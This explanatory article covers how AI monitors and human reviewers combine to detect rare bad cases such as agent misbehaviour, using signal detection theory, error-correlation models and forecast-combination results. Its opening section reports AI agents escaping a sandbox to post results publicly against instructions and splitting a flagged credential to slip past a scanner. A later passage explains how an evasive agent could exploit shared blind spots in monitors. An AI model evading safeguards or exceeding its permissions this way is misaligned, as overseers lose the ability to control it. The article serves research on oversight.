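# When Combining AI Monitors with Human Reviewers Improves Detection

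## What is being combined, and what counts as better detection?

Organisations looking for rare bad cases among many harmless ones often use an AI system and a person together. Hospitals do this to find tumours on screening images, fact-checkers to find false statements, and AI companies to find misbehaviour by their own AI agents (AI models that carry out long tasks by running commands, writing files and using other software). An *AI monitor* is an AI system that reads a case and gives a verdict or a suspicion score. A *reviewer* is a person who judges the same case and may or may not see the monitor's output. Because people and machines often make different mistakes, the two together can catch more than either would alone, but they can also do worse than the stronger of the two. The outcome depends on how far their mistakes overlap and how the organisation combines their judgements.

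OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case that such a pairing ought to catch. OpenAI was testing an agent on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The agent was told to post its results only to Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions, which asked entrants to submit results publicly on GitHub. Its sandbox, meant to isolate it from outside systems, blocked the upload. The agent spent an hour finding a vulnerability in the sandbox and then posted. On another task, a scanner detected an access credential and stopped the agent, so the agent split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later. Each step could look acceptable by itself. OpenAI's new monitor therefore reads the whole transcript of the agent's actions so far. It can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews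 what happened and lets the work continue if the alarm was false.

AI companies also run a slower version of this check. In *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a study from the AI governance research centre GovAI, monitors read transcripts after the agent has acted, and reviewers examine whatever the monitors flag. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses AI tools to search transcripts for agents that cheat on its tests, as it reports in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

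Suppose a monitor and a reviewer both check the GitHub transcript, which is a *bad case*, the kind the pipeline exists to find. If the pipeline lets it pass, that is a *miss*, and if the pipeline flags a harmless transcript, that is a *false alarm*. The *detection rate* is the share of bad cases that the pipeline flags, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are bad.

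Computing these rates requires knowing which cases are bad. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026), a formal treatment with medical examples, takes the correct labels from later validation or expert consensus. GovAI describes how AI companies instead construct synthetic attacks, which are transcripts containing the sort of harm a misaligned agent might do, and count how many the monitors flag. The companies know these transcripts are bad because they constructed them, but the resulting rate is informative only if the synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

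### Sensitivity and threshold

A monitor that gives a suspicion score needs a *threshold*, the score at which it flags a case. On a plot of all the scores, the harmless transcripts form a bell-shaped curve, with most scores near the average. The bad transcripts form a second bell further to the right. The bells overlap because some harmless work looks odd and some misbehaviour looks ordinary. The threshold is a vertical line on this plot, and the monitor raises false alarms on harmless transcripts to the right of the line and misses bad transcripts to the left.

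*Sensitivity*, written d′ and read "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two bells in units of their width (their standard deviation). This is the simplest model in signal detection theory, with normal curves of equal width, and *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) applies it to a person who works with an automated classifier. At d′ = 0 the bells coincide and the score is worthless. Under the model, anyone can recover d′ from the two rates:

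d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A monitor with d′ = 2 flags 50% of bad cases and 2.3% of harmless ones when its threshold is two standard deviations above the average score for harmless cases. If its operator lowers the threshold by one standard deviation, it flags 84% of bad cases and 16% of harmless ones. It now flags more cases but is no better at telling bad from harmless. A human reviewer also has a d′ and a threshold, even if the reviewer's "score" is only a degree of unease.

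A single accuracy figure does not separate the ability to detect flaws from the threshold for flagging them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models that audit recommendations, notes that an auditor's accuracy can change because it distinguishes flawed work better or because it flags work more readily, and that these causes call for opposite design choices. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) similarly criticizes research on people with AI aids because the usual scores for accuracy and for agreement with the AI do not show whether the aid has changed the person's threshold.

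The best place for the threshold depends on the base rate and on what each error costs. If correct answers cost nothing, the standard result is to flag a case when the evidence is at least β times as likely from a bad case as from a harmless one, where

β = (harmless cases ÷ bad cases) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

If one case in 1,000 is bad and a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold β is about 10. It rises as bad cases become rarer and falls as misses become more harmful relative to false alarms.

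### Four ways to join a monitor and a reviewer

The same monitor and reviewer can give quite different results in different arrangements. According to *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), what matters is which agents take part, in what order, and how their outputs are combined.

In *independent review*, the monitor and the reviewer each judge the case without seeing the other's output, and a fixed rule combines their verdicts. The simplest rules flag a case if either one flags it, or only if both do. Campagner and colleagues call these "diagnostic alertness" and "diagnostic skepticism". For their baseline, they also assume that, given the truth about a case, the human's verdict carries no information about the AI's. This is a stronger condition than separation, which stops the reviewer from copying the monitor but can still let the same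 well-disguised transcript fool both.

In *sequential review*, the reviewer sees the monitor's output before making the final judgement. Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, distinguish four ways to time the advice: immediately, only after the person has recorded a first answer, on request, or after a delay. (They use "sequential" only for the second; here it covers all four.) An ideal reviewer would treat the monitor's verdict as evidence. In signal detection terms, according to *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), the reviewer should use a lower threshold when the system raised an alert and a higher one when it did not. Real reviewers may move their thresholds too far and accept the monitor's output even when it is wrong, which researchers call *overreliance* or automation bias.

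Under *escalation*, a person sees only the cases that the monitor flags or is unsure about. This is the usual arrangement for agent transcripts, because agents produce far more of them than people can read. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with four automated layers before the human response: probes that read the model's internal activations, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. The detection rate of such a chain is the share of bad transcripts that the automated part passes on, multiplied by the share of those that reviewers act on. If these are 90% and 70%, the pipeline catches 63%, and even perfect reviewers could not raise that above 90%. GovAI objects to current company reporting on this point. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but later filters can discard a flagged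 transcript, and the company does not publish how many of the attacks reach a person.

*Routing* is a rule that decides, case by case, whose answer stands. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested routing on the task of judging whether each of 1,918 sentences from AI-written answers was accurate. An AI rater checked each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed. People rated the same sentences without seeing the AI's work. The human majority verdict stood where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, and the AI's verdict stood everywhere else. This left 280 sentences to the humans, who were right on 71.3% of them, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Accuracy over the whole set rose from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%. Routing differs from escalation, which decides who looks at a case, but the two can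 look identical in practice because an organisation that routes doubtful cases to people will usually show them only those cases.

Many pipelines mix these forms. When OpenAI's monitor pauses a session and the user inspects it, the process combines escalation with sequential review, because the user knows about the alert.

### Better than what?

A claim that a combination "improves detection" must specify what the combination is compared with. The easiest standard to meet is *augmentation*, which means the pipeline beats the unaided human. *Complementarity*, sometimes called synergy, means the pipeline beats the *better single source*, whichever of the AI alone and the human alone does better on the same cases.

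To illustrate the gap with invented figures, suppose that 100 of 10,000 transcripts are bad. The monitor alone catches 80 of them and the reviewer alone catches 60, each with a false alarm rate of 2%. The last two rows assume that the monitor and the reviewer err independently, which would not hold if they shared blind spots.

| Pipeline | Bad cases caught (of 100) | False alarms (of 9,900) | Accuracy |
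| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | 99.0% |
| Reviewer alone | 60 | 198 | 97.6% |
| Monitor alone | 80 | 198 | 97.8% |
| Reviewer who sees the monitor's verdict | 72 | 198 | 97.7% |
| Flag if either flags | 92 | 392 | 96.0% |
| Flag only if both flag | 48 | 4 | 99.4% |

The reviewer catches 72 bad cases with the monitor's verdict and 60 without it. This improvement is called augmentation, and an organisation that compared only its reviewers' results with and without the tool would report a success. Yet the monitor alone catches 80 bad cases with the same number of false alarms. By giving reviewers the final decision, the organisation catches eight fewer bad cases and also pays for the reviewers' time. Steyvers and Kumar point out that augmentation can mean little, because a person can achieve it by always following a more accurate AI.

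Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) observe in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* that studies which find teams outperforming unaided humans often do not check whether the teams also outperform the AI. In their illustration of 25 decisions, the AI gets 13 wrong, the human gets 15 wrong, and both are wrong on five. A perfect router, which always picks a correct source when there is one, would make only those five errors, and its 80% accuracy is the *oracle ceiling*. Their hypothetical team makes nine errors, fewer than either member. With 14, it would have beaten only the human. The team corrects six of the AI's errors, three where only the human was right and three where neither was, but makes two errors that the AI alone would have avoided. A fixed rule that accepts any yes-or-no verdict on which the human and AI agree could not have corrected the cases where both were wrong.

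Complementarity is also possible only within a limited range of AI capability. In the model of *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), this range exists only if a steadily improving AI becomes good enough to help the person before it becomes good enough to replace them. A weaker AI can do net harm because people misuse its advice, and with a stronger one the organisation does better to bypass the person. The range narrows as the AI's information overlaps more with the person's.

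Even a pipeline that beats the better single source may owe part of its gain to raising more false alarms. The "either flags" rule in the table catches 92 bad cases, 12 more than the monitor alone, but it raises about twice as many false alarms. A fair comparison is with the same monitor at a lower threshold. If the monitor's scores follow the bell-curve model, its d′ is about 2.9, and at 392 false alarms it would catch about 87 bad cases. Lowering the threshold would therefore have gained about seven of the 12 extra detections. The reviewer added the other five, but had to read all 10,000 transcripts to do so. By a strict standard, the pipeline should catch more bad cases than the better single source at the same false alarm rate and the same cost.

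Accuracy, the share of all cases that a pipeline gets right, is a poor measure when bad cases are rare. Flagging nothing scores 99.0% in the table, higher than every pipeline except the "both flag" rule, which misses more than half of the bad cases. At a base rate of 1%, a change of one percentage point in the false alarm rate affects accuracy as much as a change of 99 points in the detection rate. This matters for the formal literature because Campagner and colleagues define synergy by accuracy. They note that requiring both the AI and the human to flag a case can be more accurate than the human alone when the condition is rare, because it cuts false alarms. By their definition, the "both flag" rule in the table achieves synergy, although it catches fewer bad cases than either the monitor or the reviewer alone.

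The definition of complementarity still works with a better measure than accuracy. Hemmer and colleagues define it for any measure of loss, so an organisation can decide how heavily to weight each kind of error. In the table, "either flags" has the lowest loss if a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, while "both flag" has the lowest if a miss is only as bad as five. Which pipeline is better therefore depends on a ratio that someone has to choose.

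### Reasons for people that are not about accuracy

An organisation may still have good reason to include people in a pipeline that fails all of these tests. A flag does not determine what should happen next, and the organisation may want a named person to be accountable for shutting down a colleague's work or letting it run. In other cases people disagree about what the right answer is, and therefore about the detection rate. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) observes that Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, covers the protection of fundamental rights as well as errors of accuracy. Its example is fairness in hiring, where it is unclear whether the person overseeing the system must accept the provider's idea of what is fair.

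These reasons need their own defence. Someone who keeps reviewers for accountability should be able to show that the reviewers have the time and authority to overrule the monitor. A higher detection rate would not show that, and reviewers do not catch more bad cases just because they can answer for their decisions.

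## How much does a second check catch when both share blind spots?

A reviewer can correct a monitor only on cases that the monitor gets wrong and the reviewer gets right. Two accuracy figures do not show how many such cases there are: if a monitor and a reviewer are each right 70% of the time, they may fail on the same 30% of cases or on entirely different ones. To find out, an organisation has to have both judge the same cases and count four outcomes. For the 25 decisions in Hemmer and colleagues' illustration, the counts are:

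| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human right | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Human wrong | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 12 | 13 | 25 |

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) names the two cells in which the human and the AI disagree. The *opportunity*, Ω, is the share of cases in which the human is right and the AI is wrong (8 of 25, or 32%). The *risk*, R, is the share in which the AI is right and the human is wrong (10 of 25, or 40%). If the organisation starts with the AI's answers and replaces some of them with the human's, each replacement corrects an error in an Ω case, introduces one in an R case, and changes nothing in any other case. Replacing answers therefore improves accuracy only if it covers more Ω cases than R cases.

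A perfect router would take all of Ω and none of R, which is where the pair's 80% oracle ceiling comes from:

oracle ceiling = AI's accuracy + Ω = 48% + 32% = 80%

Adding R to the human's accuracy gives the same figure, 40% + 40% = 80%. The router therefore beats the AI by Ω and the human by R, so its gain over the better single source is the smaller of these, min(Ω, R), which is 32 percentage points here. The gain can't exceed the better source's error rate, so a reviewer can add at most two percentage points to a monitor that is 98% accurate.

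If the human and the AI erred independently, both would be wrong on 52% × 60% = 31.2% of cases. In the illustration, both are wrong on only 20%. Shi and colleagues call the difference *excess joint error*:

C = Pr(both wrong) − Pr(human wrong) × Pr(AI wrong)

C is the covariance of the two errors, here −11.2 points. If the two accuracies stay fixed, each extra point of C lowers both Ω and R by one point, and so lowers the most a router could gain by one point. Dividing C by √(h(1 − h) × a(1 − a)), where h and a are the human's and the AI's error rates, gives the *error correlation* φ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. Hemmer and colleagues' imaginary pair has φ = −0.46, which makes it unusually well matched. At φ = 0.41, the value Shi and colleagues measured between people and AI models on safety-related tasks, the same two accuracies would allow a gain of at most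 11 points.

### Flagging if either flags, or only if both do

Nobody has a perfect router, so an organisation with two yes-or-no verdicts needs a fixed rule for disagreements. The "either" rule flags a case if at least one source flags it. When the sources disagree on a bad case, the one that flagged it is right, so this rule reaches the oracle ceiling and misses only the bad cases that both sources miss. However, it also passes on every false alarm from either source. The "both" rule flags a case only if both sources flag it, so it raises only the false alarms they share but misses every bad case that either of them misses.

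Engineers use the "either" rule where a miss is far worse than a false alarm. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes a plant protection system with two separate channels, either of which can shut the plant down on its own. *Improving Performance in Detection Systems* (Martinez-Moyano, 2009) models two security screeners under both rules.

The "either" rule depends on shared misses and the "both" rule on shared false alarms, so an organisation needs separate values of φ for bad and harmless cases. A single φ over all cases mixes the two, and if bad cases are rare, it reflects almost only false alarms.

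Suppose a monitor and a reviewer each detect 70% of bad cases with a 1% false alarm rate, and err independently. Both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of bad cases, so "either" detects 91%. Its false alarm rate is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%, about twice that of one detector. The fair comparison is again with one detector at a lower threshold:

d′ = z(0.70) − z(0.01) = 0.52 + 2.33 = 2.85

At a false alarm rate of 1.99%, z is −2.06, so the detector's z(detection rate) is 2.85 − 2.06 = 0.79, which corresponds to a detection rate of 79%. The organisation could have gained about nine of the 21 points by which "either" beats the original detector by moving a threshold. The second source contributes the other 12.

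Now suppose φ is 0.3 for both bad and harmless cases. Among bad cases, the correlation adds 0.3 × (0.3 × 0.7) = 6.3 percentage points to the share that both sources miss, raising it from 9% to 15.3%, so "either" detects 84.7%. Among harmless cases, the share that both flag rises from 0.01% to 0.01% + 0.3 × (0.01 × 0.99) = 0.307%. The false alarm rate of "either" falls slightly because more false alarms coincide.

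| Rule | φ | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Detection rate of one detector at that false alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either flags | 0 | 91.0% | 1.99% | 79% |
| Either flags | 0.3 | 84.7% | 1.69% | 77% |
| Both flag | 0 | 49.0% | 0.01% | 19% |
| Both flag | 0.3 | 55.3% | 0.31% | 54% |

When errors overlap, the "either" rule still beats the loosened detector by eight points. The "both" rule is far better than one strict detector if errors are independent, but at φ = 0.3 it beats that detector by only about one point, so the organisation could do without the reviewer. The figures for very low false alarm rates assume that suspicion scores follow a bell curve even far out in the tail, which real scores may not do.

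### What two flags mean when bad cases are rare

Shared false alarms matter most when someone has to decide what to do about a flag. In a million cases with a base rate of 0.1%, 1,000 are bad and 999,000 are harmless. One of the detectors above flags 700 of the bad cases and 9,990 of the harmless ones, so a flagged case has a 6.5% chance of being bad (700 ÷ 10,690).

If the errors are independent, both detectors flag 490 bad cases and about 100 harmless ones. A case flagged by both then has an 83% chance of being bad, which may be high enough to justify shutting down an agent or calling in an investigator. If the errors are correlated at φ = 0.3, both detectors flag 553 bad cases and 3,067 harmless ones, so the chance falls to 15%.

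A detector is 70 times as likely to flag a bad case as a harmless one, so a first flag multiplies the odds that the case is bad by 70. An independent second flag multiplies them by 70 again. At φ = 0.3, however, once one detector has flagged a harmless case, the other also flags it 31% of the time, rather than 1%. For a bad case, it does so 79% of the time. The second flag therefore multiplies the odds by 79 ÷ 31, or about 2.6.

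Nearly all of this loss comes from shared false alarms on harmless cases. If only the misses overlapped, two flags would still mean an 85% chance that the case is harmful. Even a small overlap matters, since φ = 0.05 on both harmful and harmless cases lowers that chance to 46%. A reviewer who assumed independence would be as confident as before, even though more than half of the cases flagged by both checks would be harmless.

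*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives a medical example of the favourable case. A disease is so rare that neither the physician's evidence nor the AI's alone makes it probable enough to treat. The AI's evidence is then far more useful when added to the physician's than it is alone. But the example assumes that the two sets of evidence are independent, given whether the patient has the disease. If the physician and the AI were both reacting to the same misleading shadow on a scan, their agreement would add little.

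### Why separate detectors fail on the same cases

Software engineers once assumed that teams working separately would make independent errors. They relied on this in *N-version programming*, in which several teams each write the same program and a vote among the finished programs decides the output. The vote was meant to mask any one team's mistakes.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why separation is not enough. They imagined a whole population of programmers and let θ(x) be the share of them whose programs would fail on input x. They called this the intensity of coincident errors; later writers call it the *difficulty function*. If an organisation draws two programs at random, then on any particular input they fail independently, and both fail with probability θ(x)². But nobody knows in advance which input will arrive.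 Averaging over inputs gives

Pr(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is how often both programs would fail on the same input if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of difficulty across inputs. Unless practically every input is equally hard, this variance is positive, and the programs fail together more often than independence predicts. This happens because one program's failure is evidence that the input is hard, which makes the other more likely to fail.

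A small example from Littlewood and colleagues has five possible inputs, one of which makes up 99% of use and never causes a failure. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If two programs failed independently, both would fail together 0.0034% of the time. They actually do so 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often, because all the failures fall on the few hard inputs.

Variation in difficulty alone can produce the φ of 0.3 used above, even if the monitor's and the reviewer's errors are independent on any one transcript. Suppose half of the bad transcripts are easy and half are hard, and that the monitor and the reviewer each miss 5% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones. Each then misses 30% overall. Both miss the same 0.25% of the easy transcripts and the same 30.25% of the hard ones, which averages 15.25% and gives a φ of 0.30.

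A person and an AI do not come from one population, though, and what is hard for one may be easy for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed for this by giving each way of developing a program its own difficulty function:

Pr(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Two sufficiently different methods could do better than independence, because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. If the reviewer missed only 5% of the transcripts that the monitor finds hard, and 55% of those it finds easy, both would miss the same transcript in 2.75% of bad cases. The "either" rule would then detect 97% of bad cases, compared with 91% under independence. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. They expect most pairs to fall between independence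 and the full overlap of two draws from one population, and conclude that engineers have to measure the dependence.

Organisations sometimes increase the overlap on purpose. Security agencies value training that makes officers judge alike, so Martinez-Moyano starts from two screeners with identical judgement policies. Such training helps ensure a minimum standard, but it also makes the officers' difficulty functions more similar, so the second officer catches less of what the first one misses.

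### Programs written apart that failed together

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of the independence assumption. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each worked from the same specification to write a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work, put each program through 200 acceptance tests, and then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

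The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. Instead, this happened on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed.

Some of the shared mistakes were very specific. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. More than one, when checking whether three points lie on a line, allowed for an angle of 0 degrees but forgot that it can also be 180. All the common faults in the preliminary analysis appeared at both universities, so a shared classroom does not explain them. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when a questionnaire asked which parts of the problem were hardest.

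Proponents of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed it. The result held up when Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the agents the original specification and varied the agent software, the underlying model and the programming language. Of 69 configurations, 48 produced a program that passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently.

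The two studies disagree about what caused the common faults. Knight and Leveson thought that none came from the specification, which had already been debugged in earlier use. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to places where that same specification is hard or ambiguous. If Ron and colleagues are right, a monitor and a reviewer working from the same written definition of misbehaviour will share a blind spot wherever that definition has a gap.

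Redundancy still helped despite this much overlap. Littlewood and colleagues report that, in the 1986 data, voting among three programs was on average about ten times as reliable as a single program, although some trios did worse than some single programs. In Ron and colleagues' data, a single program failed 387 times on average and a trio 131 times. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 11,844 never failed, so the others failed about 416 times each on average, slightly more than the average for a single program. Voting removed a fault completely when only one member had it, but did nothing when two members shared it.

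Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much of the benefit of voting remains when programs tend to fail together. They had twelve language models solve 224 programming problems, simulated votes among the solutions, and divided the actual gain in reliability by the gain that independent failures would have allowed. The ratio was 0.43 for votes among three programs and 0.44 for votes among five. It fell below 0.3 when all the programs came from one model. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the style of prompt. This fits the finding by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) that minor differences in how people develop software would do little to reduce correlated failures.

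These figures all concern programs, and most concern majority votes, so they do not predict φ for a monitor and a reviewer. The mechanism does carry over, because it requires only that cases vary in difficulty and that mostly the same cases are hard for both detectors. Agent transcripts plausibly meet both conditions. If an agent's decisive action is missing from the log, or looks exactly like routine debugging, a person and a model will both struggle to detect it.

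### A person and a machine

In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) extended the theory to such mixed pairs. They studied software that marks suspicious features on breast X-rays for a human reader. Ideally, the reader examines the films alone, then looks at the software's marks and reconsiders. A feature then goes unnoticed only if both miss it. As with two programs, the probability of this is the product of their miss rates plus the covariance of difficulty. The software does not help the reader interpret the feature correctly once it has been noticed.

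The authors doubted that readers would keep to this procedure, so they also modelled a reader who sees the marks from the start. For each class of cancers, this model needs the software's miss rate and two miss rates for the reader, one for cancers that the software has marked and one for those it has not. Their worked example uses invented figures of realistic size:

| Class | Share of cancers | Software misses | Reader misses if the software marked it | Reader misses if it did not |
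| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 90% | 7% | 14% | 18% |
| Difficult | 10% | 41% | 40% | 90% |

Together, the reader and the software miss 18.9% of cancers. If the developers made the software miss only a tenth as many difficult cancers, that figure would fall to 17.1%. The same improvement on easy cancers would lower it only to 18.7%, because readers find most of those anyway. A developer who looked at the software alone would wrongly choose to improve it on easy cancers, which are so numerous that they account for most of its misses.

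Strigini and colleagues warn that the gap between 40% and 90% has two possible explanations. The software's marks might help readers find difficult cancers. Or the "difficult" class might contain both easier cancers, which the software and the reader both tend to find, and harder ones, which both tend to miss. The gap would then appear even if readers ignored the marks, in which case better software would not help them.

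The result also depends on the mix of cases. With 20% difficult cancers, as in the example's clinical trial, the pair misses 23.5% of cancers instead of 18.9%. An agent that tries to avoid detection may be able to change this mix by choosing how it misbehaves. Suppose it learns to produce only the hard kind of transcript from the earlier example, of which the monitor and the reviewer each miss 55%. The share of misbehaviour that escapes both checks then doubles from 15% to 30%. But φ falls from 0.3 to 0 because difficulty no longer varies, so an organisation that tracked only this error correlation would think its two checks had become more independent.

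## When does a weaker second detector still help?

The "either" and "both" rules count a poor detector's verdict as heavily as a good one's. An organisation that has suspicion scores rather than just verdicts can give the better detector's scores more weight. In 1969, J. M. Bates and Clive Granger worked out the best weights for a similar problem, combining two forecasts of the same quantity. In their first example, which *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) reproduces, the average of two statistical models' forecasts of airline passenger miles flown in 1953 was more accurate than either forecast.

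Suppose that both forecasts are unbiased, meaning that they are right on average, and that their errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ. A combination puts weight w on the first forecast and 1 − w on the second. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, restate Bates and Granger's result that its error variance is smallest when

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

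and that the variance is then

σ₁²σ₂²(1 − ρ²) ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

If σ₁ is 1, σ₂ is 2 and the errors are independent, the better forecast gets a weight of 0.8 and the combination has an error variance of 0.8. That is 20% below the better forecast's variance of 1, even though the other forecast has a variance of 4. If the correlation ρ between the errors is 0.25, the weight rises to 0.875 and the gain shrinks to about 6%. At ρ = 0.5, the better forecast gets all the weight and combining the forecasts gives no gain.

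In general, the gain is zero when ρ equals the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger. This correlation arises if the worse forecast is the better one plus unrelated noise, in which case it adds no information to the better one.

### From forecasts to suspicion scores

The same arithmetic works for detectors. Here ρ is the *score correlation*, which measures how far the noise in two suspicion scores moves together among cases of the same kind, bad or harmless. Rescale each detector's scores so that harmless cases average 0 and bad cases average 1. Each score is now an unbiased guess at the truth, with an error spread of 1/d′. A weighted average of the two keeps the same averages of 0 and 1, so the weights that minimise its noise also maximise its sensitivity. Substituting 1/d₁ and 1/d₂ for σ₁ and σ₂ gives

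combined d′² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) ÷ (1 − ρ²)

If the scores follow the bell-curve model, with the same ρ for bad and harmless cases, no other way of combining them does better. Sorkin and Dai (1993), in *Psychoacoustic models of group signal detection*, likewise found that an ideal group's performance depends on the number of detectors, their individual sensitivities and the correlation among their observations.

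The weaker detector adds nothing when ρ equals its d′ divided by the stronger detector's. At a false alarm rate of 1%, a monitor with d′ = 2 detects 37% of bad cases on its own, and a reviewer with d′ = 1 detects 9%. In the table, "equal weights" means dividing each score by the standard deviation of its noise and adding the results.

| ρ | Best weight on the reviewer, per unit on the monitor | d′ with best weights | Detection rate at 1% false alarms | d′ with equal weights | Detection rate at 1% false alarms |
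| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.24 | 46% | 2.12 | 42% |
| 0.125 | 0.40 | 2.14 | 43% | 2.00 | 37% |
| 0.25 | 0.29 | 2.07 | 40% | 1.90 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.00 | 37% | 1.73 | 28% |
| 0.75 | −0.40 | 2.14 | 43% | 1.60 | 23% |

An independent reviewer with half the monitor's sensitivity can therefore add nine points to the detection rate, but even a modest correlation between the two can erase this gain. With equal weights, the pair does worse than the monitor alone once ρ exceeds 0.125. If an organisation wrongly assumes independence and gives the monitor twice the reviewer's weight, the pair does worse once ρ exceeds about 0.31.

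If the two detectors are equally sensitive, the combined d′ is √(2 ÷ (1 + ρ)) times that of either one, so combining them gives some gain at any correlation below 1. *Normative evidence weighing and accumulation in correlated environments* derives the corresponding rule for updating beliefs, which is to add the evidence from the two sources, expressed as log odds, and divide by 1 + ρ. People in that study adjusted appropriately for the correlation, though in a simple perceptual task.

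Above ρ = 0.5 the gain in the example returns, but only because the reviewer gets a negative weight. This can make sense if, for example, long and messy transcripts raise both scores and the reviewer's score reflects little except messiness. Subtracting some of the reviewer's score then removes noise from the monitor's. Radchenko and colleagues warn that a small error in the estimated correlation can change the weights a lot in this region. Forecasters usually set negative weights to zero for this reason, although the researchers found that a different cut-off often works better. A monitoring team would also have to defend a rule that counts a reviewer's suspicion in the agent's favour. For most purposes, then, a weaker reviewer stops being useful once ρ reaches the ratio of the two sensitivities.

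In *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, Elvers and Elrif (1997) had a person and an automated alarm watch a system for abnormal states while the person also did an easy or a difficult tracking task. The researchers varied how readily the person and the alarm each responded, and whether the information they monitored was independent, partly independent or dependent. The pair's sensitivity fell as the information became more dependent. The alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks, especially in the more dependent conditions, which the researchers thought were closer to real life. Some of those drawbacks may come from how people respond to alarms rather than from the overlap in information. Still, the experiment suggests that what a reviewer gets to read matters. A reviewer who can inspect the agent's files or question its user has information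 that the monitor lacked, unlike one who sees only the excerpt the monitor scored.

### Why calculated weights often disappoint

Weights estimated from data often do worse than equal weights, even though the best possible weights never could. Economists call this the *forecast combination puzzle*. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 50 years of research and finds agreement that simple combinations are hard to beat. In M4, a large forecasting competition, an equal-weight combination came third for yearly data, ahead of many methods that were more elaborate.

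The usual explanation is that nobody knows the best weights. Forecasters estimate them from past errors, and the estimates are noisy. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, show that if the estimated weight is independent of the forecasts, this noise adds

var(w) × var(difference between the two forecasts)

to the error variance. Equal weights avoid this cost because there is nothing to estimate. The researchers ran a million simulations in which a forecaster had 30 past observations from which to estimate the weights. The table shows the error variance in two of their settings. The figures for the better forecast alone follow from their formulas.

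| Method | Two equally accurate forecasts | One forecast with less than half the other's error variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better forecast alone | 1.19 | 2.32 |
| Equal weights | 1.03 | 2.71 |
| Estimated weights, ignoring the correlation | 1.03 | 2.32 |
| Estimated weights, including the correlation | 1.07 | 2.28 |

When the forecasts were equally accurate, equal weights did slightly better than the estimated, supposedly optimal weights. When one forecast was much better, equal weights were the worst choice, and the estimated weights reduced the error variance by about 16% relative to them. Most studies of the puzzle use equal weights as their benchmark, but the estimated weights gained less than 2% over the better forecast alone. They succeeded mainly by giving the worse forecast very little influence.

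Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, examine how much the best weights can improve a combined forecast. Estimating those weights from past cases adds error. With m sources and T past cases, even in the conditions most favourable to estimation, the best weights have to reduce the error variance by more than about (m − 1) ÷ T to outweigh that added error. For two sources and 40 cases, the threshold is 2.5%. Professional forecasters of American GDP are about equally accurate and make positively correlated errors, so the best weights can improve their combined forecast only a little. Elliott and Liao formed 6,648 groups of three such forecasters, and in about half of the groups a simple average did better than estimated weights on new data.

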